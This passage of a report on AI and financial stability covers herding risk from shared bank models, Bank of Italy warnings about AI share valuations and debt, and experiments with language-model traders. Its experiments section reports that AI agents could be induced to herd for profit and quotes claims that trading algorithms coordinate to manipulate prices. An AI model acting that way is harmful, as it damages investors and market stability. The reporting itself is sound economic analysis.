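Signorini was president of IVASS, the insurance supervisor, at the time, so his speech also expressed its view. He said that AI could improve services such as claims handling and that machine learning could help tailor insurance to individual needs. He was concerned about consent to the use of personal data and about systematic bias. IVASS and the Bank were working on AI tools for supervision, and he saw the processing of customers' complaints as a promising use.

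The AI Act classes risk assessment and pricing for individuals as high-risk in life and health insurance, but not in motor or home insurance. For financial stability, a pricing error is usually less dangerous in an annual motor policy than in a loan, because the insurer can correct the price at the next renewal. A life insurer may be stuck with the wrong price for decades. Errors in claims handling mostly hurt the customer, who is paid late or not at all.

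### Who has warned about herding

These models have so far been a problem only for the institutions that use them, but herding could make them a problem for the whole financial system. Panetta did not raise herding in the July 2025 speech, the Concluding Remarks of May 2026 or his remarks of 2 July 2026 on finance for innovation.

His colleagues came closer to describing herding, though they didn't use the word. Signorini listed "macro risks potentially arising from increased interdependence" among the issues that people often mention. Scotti said in April 2026 that interactions among market participants can amplify both efficiencies and risks where automated processes influence trading and prices. Both statements are broad enough to include herding, but they also cover other risks, such as reliance on a shared supplier.

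*Irrational intelligence*, an article from GABV, an international network of values-based banks, quotes a warning that widespread use of similar models could make investors interpret information more uniformly, and so lead to herd behaviour or bubbles. GABV adds that investors who don't use AI also know this, and may buy simply because they expect the programs to buy.

### Ten banks and one group of borrowers

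An invented example shows why similarity between models matters even when the models are no worse. Ten banks lend to restaurants, and each bank has a 5 per cent chance in any year of badly misjudging the restaurants. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Average number of banks in error | Chance that five or more err together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.5 | 0.006% |
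| Ten separate models, all trained on good years | 0.5 | 1.9% |
| Five banks share a model, five have their own | 0.5 | 5% |
| All ten share one model | 0.5 | 5% |

If ten banks use independent models, half of them go wrong together about once in 16,000 years, but if they share one model, all ten go wrong together once in twenty years. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who inspected the banks one at a time would see no difference.

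The second row assumes that one year in ten is bad. Each model then has a 32 per cent chance of error in a bad year and 2 per cent in a good one, which still averages 5 per cent. No firm shares a supplier or copies another, yet joint failure is about 300 times as likely as with independent models, because a recession makes every model more likely to err at the same time. Panetta's caution about the economic cycle is therefore relevant to herding, though he didn't make the connection. A bank that tests its model against a recession protects itself and also makes a simultaneous failure less likely.

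If the models underestimate risk, the banks take losses together. If they overestimate it, all ten banks will refuse the same sound restaurant, whereas with independent models one of them might have lent to it. So the firms that Panetta hopes AI will help, those with limited or unusual records, have the most to lose if every bank makes the same mistake about them.

There are two good objections to this example. First, a shared model might be better. If it cut the chance of error from 5 to 2 per cent, the average number of banks in error would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and most borrowers and banks would gain, though the rare bad year would still hit everyone. Second, banks were not independent before AI. They have long used the same credit registers and similar statistics, and they made similar mistakes about property before 2008. We would need to know how much more alike their decisions become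 when they switch to a shared model, which the Italian adoption surveys don't measure.

### Experiments on whether AI agents herd

The most direct test of this worry found evidence against it. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models in place of people. Each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. People in such experiments often ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The AI agents relied mostly on their own information and made more rational decisions than the human participants had. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice could reduce bubbles caused by herding. However, they could still induce the agents to herd by telling them to maximise profit in settings where following others was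 profitable.

This is good evidence about imitation, but the experiment tested whether each agent would use its own hint. The ten banks use the same model and the same data, so they have, in effect, the same hint. They would all reach the same decision even if each behaved perfectly rationally and none looked at the others.

At Sintra, Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania raised another possibility, that trading algorithms can coordinate to manipulate prices. Reuters quotes him as saying that they do manage this, "creating bubbles leading to crashes". That would be closer to collusion than to herding, since the programs profit from the swings they cause. A trading program can act and see the result thousands of times a day, but a lender learns whether it was right only after months or years, so algorithms have much less opportunity to learn this way in credit.

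Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, is mainly concerned about speed. He has argued that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. In a panic, an institution has to choose between staying and getting out, and those that get out first receive the best prices. If AI makes that choice for many institutions, each has a reason to decide faster than the others. No crisis has yet tested this argument. It also assumes that institutions let AI act without a person's approval, which, by Scotti's description, is still uncommon in Italian finance. But a faster crisis would leave the authorities less time to respond. A supervisor who finds that ten banks misjudge restaurants can ask them to review their models over the next quarter, but if the same ten are selling bonds, the sale may be over before the supervisor can act. Danielsson has therefore suggested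 that authorities set up their own AI systems and emergency lending that starts automatically.

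## Share prices and debts of AI companies

In his speech to the Italian Banking Association on 15 July 2026, Panetta discussed the companies that build and sell AI. Savers, insurers and funds around the world own these companies' shares and bonds.

### The July 2026 warning

Demand for AI services was growing fast, Panetta said, and makers of advanced semiconductors could not keep up as the big technology companies rushed to build data centres. Chip prices rose, the makers' margins reached exceptional levels, and their shares climbed steeply. He said some of these share prices seemed to assume that such margins would last for a long time, but more production capacity, new competitors or a different technology could end them sooner. In a footnote he pointed to China, which has stepped up its efforts to develop a chip industry.

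Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If a rival forces the price down to $25,000, the profit per chip falls from $30,000 to $15,000, so the company's annual profit halves if it sells as many chips as before. If investors also expect less growth and pay 20 times annual profit for the company instead of 30, its shares lose two thirds of their value.

Firms that provide AI services face similar pressure from new entrants and cheaper models. They also need a lot of money for computing capacity. Many have borrowed more on the bond market, while others have issued new shares or listed on a stock exchange. Panetta considered the borrowers more vulnerable, both to tighter credit and to disappointing earnings. A hypothetical company that borrowed $7 billion at 6 per cent to build data centres would pay $420 million a year in interest. If its operating profit fell from $1 billion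 to $500 million, it could still cover the interest. If it also had to refinance at 9 per cent, the interest would rise to $630 million, more than its operating profit.

Panetta also saw signs that investors were underestimating risk. Share prices had risen together with interest rates, and risk premiums had fallen to twenty-year lows. The technology-heavy Nasdaq remained volatile while broader indices were calm. The Korean market, which is particularly exposed to makers of data-centre components, had fallen by 25 per cent in a few weeks. A fall of that size after a large rise need not ruin long-term holders, because an index that triples and then loses a quarter is still more than twice its starting level.

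Panetta said that markets were exposed to corrections, possibly sudden ones, but he did not predict a crash or give a date. He asked investors to manage their exposures prudently where optimism was most intense.

### How the warning developed

In Venice on 21 February, Panetta had made a more general argument that did not single out chipmakers. US technology shares had risen twice as fast as the whole market since the beginning of 2023. He acknowledged that many AI firms had sound balance sheets, ample cash and strong competitive positions. But they were paying for their investments up front, while most of the revenue would come later, and competition could reduce their profit margins.

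Panetta gave more detail on debt in the February speech. Borrowing was new to a sector that had financed its investments from its own resources. He cited credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Between the end of October 2025 and the speech, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt rose from $440,000 to $610,000 for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and from $75,000 to $160,000 for the software and cloud company Oracle. Over the same period, Oracle's shares fell by more than 40 per cent and Microsoft's by more than 25 per cent, while Alphabet's rose by about 10 per cent. He took this as a sign that investors were becoming more selective.

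By the Concluding Remarks of 29 May, war in the Persian Gulf had become the main concern. Share prices had fallen and then recovered, and Panetta said the recovery might mean that investors were underestimating the war's economic effects. He found rising share prices hard to reconcile with the surge in long-term interest rates in the preceding weeks. He also recalled that investors had sought higher returns in less transparent markets and that private credit (loans from funds instead of banks) had expanded rapidly.

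Investors' caution in February did not last. By July, share prices in some sectors had reached new peaks, and Panetta gave a more specific warning about them. On 21 September, according to a headline from Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, he called valuations of AI profitability optimistic and warned of sharp corrections.

### Calculating the equity risk premium

The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. Nobody can observe it directly, so Panetta estimated it for the US market from the S&P 500 index of large companies:

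**equity risk premium = (average earnings over ten years ÷ index value) − real interest rate**

The first term estimates the real return on shares. The real interest rate is a ten-year market interest rate minus the inflation investors expect, which he took from inflation swap prices. According to a note in the February version, earnings and the index are both at constant prices. Higher share prices lower the first term and higher real interest rates increase what he subtracts, so the premium shrinks quickly when both rise.

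In an invented example, companies in an index have earned 100 a year on average over ten years, the index stands at 4,000 and the real interest rate is 1.5 per cent. The expected return on shares is 100 ÷ 4,000, or 2.5 per cent, which leaves a premium of one percentage point. The table shows how far the index must fall for the premium to rise, if earnings and the interest rate stay the same.

| Premium (percentage points) | Required return on shares | Index value | Fall |
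|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5% | 4,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 3,333 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 3.5% | 2,857 | 29% |
| 2.5 | 4.0% | 2,500 | 38% |

A rise of one percentage point in the premium therefore lowers share prices by more than a quarter, even if no company earns less. A rise of one percentage point in the real interest rate would have the same effect if the premium stayed at one percentage point. The index could stay at 4,000 despite either rise if average earnings grew by 40 per cent, but that would take time because the average covers ten years and each new year replaces only one of them.

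The ten-year average also makes fast-growing companies look more expensive. For an index that costs 25 times its latest annual earnings, the formula gives an expected return of about 3.5 per cent if earnings have grown by 3 per cent a year, but about 2.7 per cent if they have grown by 10 per cent a year, because the average then includes more years of much lower profits. Some of the fall to twenty-year lows may therefore come from rapid earnings growth. But Panetta worried that today's chip profits are unusually high, and a measure based only on the latest year would treat them as normal.

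### From share prices to banks and savers

Panetta says that rising AI share prices have supported household spending, mainly in the United States. A fall in those prices would presumably reduce that spending. Italian exporters would then sell less to America, and some might struggle to repay their banks.

In February, Panetta warned that an abrupt market correction could reduce Italian banks' income from fees. Growth in that income was part of the reason the banks had stayed very profitable while their net interest income fell. A bank that charges 1 per cent a year to manage customers' savings earns €100 million on €10 billion. If the savings shrink to €8 billion, it earns €80 million, and frightened customers may also stop buying new funds. This would hurt profits, but it is unlikely to make a sound bank fail.

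Loans could do more damage. Panetta warned of contagion from opaque parts of the credit market, citing failures such as First Brands and Tricolor in the United States. Banks and private credit funds had both financed firms of this kind. These were not AI companies, but AI companies are also turning to private credit. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes this shift. A European bank with no loans to data-centre companies could still lose money if it has lent to a fund that holds such loans.

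Collateral and funding are two standard ways a market fall spreads, though Panetta did not work through them in these speeches. An investor who borrows €60 against shares worth €100 gives the lender a cushion of €40. After a 29 per cent fall, the shares are worth €71 and the cushion is €11, so the lender asks for more collateral or sells the shares, and such sales push prices down further. In the same week, lenders to a bank that relies on short-term market funding may demand more security or a higher interest rate.

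Insurers and pension funds would mainly lose on their investments. A pension fund with a fifth of its assets in US shares would lose just under 6 per cent of its total assets if those shares fell by 29 per cent. If it pays pensions over decades, it can usually wait for prices to recover. Insurers bear the loss themselves on policies with a guaranteed return, but customers bear most of it on policies linked to investment funds.

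Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, said on 16 November that euro-area investment funds had greatly increased their holdings of AI-related shares and debt, while households were putting more of their savings into those funds (The Brussels Times, *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors*, 2026).

Italian banks would enter such a shock in good condition. In July, bad loans net of provisions were 1 per cent of the total, compared with more than 8 per cent ten years earlier. Less significant banks had capital equal to 18.6 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, according to the Concluding Remarks. EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026) reported that in early December the ECB also considered euro area banks resilient and saw greater weaknesses among other financial institutions. A fall in AI shares would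 therefore probably reach Italian banks indirectly, through funds, savers and the wider economy.

### The case for high prices

The AI boom has produced real sales and profits. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $57 billion for the quarter to October 2025, up 62 per cent from a year earlier. The companies investing most in AI were already profitable before the boom, whereas many companies in the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s had hardly any earnings. Chip prices rose because customers wanted more chips than the industry could make. If AI makes workers much more productive across the economy, as Panetta also expects, today's earnings may be a poor guide to those of 2035.

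Cheaper models could also help the industry, because people may use so much more AI that total spending rises. In May, Panetta made a similar argument about jobs, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption. Cheaper chips would hurt chipmakers but help the companies that buy them, so AI shares need not all fall together.

Relative to GDP, Aldasoro and colleagues found in January 2026, the rise in AI investment was similar to the US shale-oil boom of the mid-2010s and about half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. AI investment has continued since then.

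These are good reasons to expect AI to be important and profitable, but the current shareholders of AI companies may not receive the profits. Competition can pass the benefits on to customers through lower prices. This would fit Panetta's view that the greatest gains from a new technology often go to those who apply it. Italian manufacturers could gain a great deal from cheap AI while shares in the companies that supply it fall.

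The size of a boom matters less for financial stability than how investors finance it. When the dot-com bubble burst, shareholders bore most of the losses and few banks failed. The housing boom that ended in 2008 was financed with debt, and its collapse caused large banks to fail. Panetta's point about rising debt at AI companies is therefore more important for banks than his point about expensive shares, even though a fall in share prices would be easier to see.

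### Markets in autumn 2026

On 14 September the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell by 5.86 per cent, its largest one-day drop since 1 July, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ. Anthropic and OpenAI had called for the whole industry to slow AI development, which brought them into conflict with the Trump administration and led investors to sell technology shares. Investors also began to question whether the data-centre boom could continue. A slowdown in AI development was a different threat to demand from those in Panetta's July warning, which was about competition and credit.

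Credit conditions had also tightened. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5 per cent on the same day for the first time since October 2023. US margin debt, which investors take on to buy securities, had grown by 77 per cent in fourteen months to more than $1.5 trillion. Forced sales of the kind described above could therefore be larger than a year earlier.

The ECB's leaders were by then at least as worried as Panetta. Its president, Christine Lagarde, said AI valuations were very high and a correction was entirely possible, though nobody could know when. Vujčić said the valuations might or might not eventually prove justified. In August, Malin Andersson and four other ECB economists had argued that a correction would be a matter of financial stability for the euro area, not only a problem for investors. Vujčić's November speech was sharper, and Euronews ran the headline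 *ECB warns AI share boom could end in 'abrupt repricing'* (2026). The general correction these officials feared had not yet happened.

### Why Panetta still wants more risk capital

In the July speech, Panetta also asked insurers and pension funds to take more risk by providing more private equity (stakes in companies that are mostly not listed on a stock exchange) and venture capital (finance for young firms). Private equity makes up only 0.5 per cent of Italian insurers' investments and 0.7 per cent of pension funds', and their share of the venture capital market is negligible.

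Panetta preferred shares to loans for financing innovative firms because a lender loses its money if the project fails but earns only interest if it succeeds, while a shareholder also gets part of the gain. Patents and software also make poor collateral. Insurers and pension funds are well suited to holding such shares because they can often wait many years for a return.

Insurers' investment in venture funds is still in some tension with his warning about AI shares. Venture funds often value young technology firms by comparing them with listed ones, so an insurer that invests during a boom may pay too much. The insurer then can't sell easily, and it may take months to recognise a loss because the shares aren't traded daily.

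The best reply to this objection is that the sums are small relative to an insurer's portfolio. An insurer with €100 billion of investments and 0.5 per cent in private equity has €500 million there. If it quadruples this to €2 billion and its private equity holdings then lose half their value, it loses €1 billion, or 1 per cent of its portfolio. It can also commit the money over several years to avoid buying everything at the peak. Cheaper chips would hurt American chipmakers but might help a young Italian firm that makes medical equipment.

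The reply is weaker if most of the new money goes into AI start-ups at prices set in the United States, or if there are too few good firms to invest in. Panetta acknowledged that large Italian investors already struggle to find a broad and steady supply of such investments, and that small ones lack the expertise to choose fund managers. If their money arrived faster than new projects, it would mostly push up prices. He therefore proposed funds of funds with strict selection criteria, which would pool investors' money and spread it across several specialised funds. Small pension funds could then take part without judging each start-up themselves, though they would pay an extra layer of fees.
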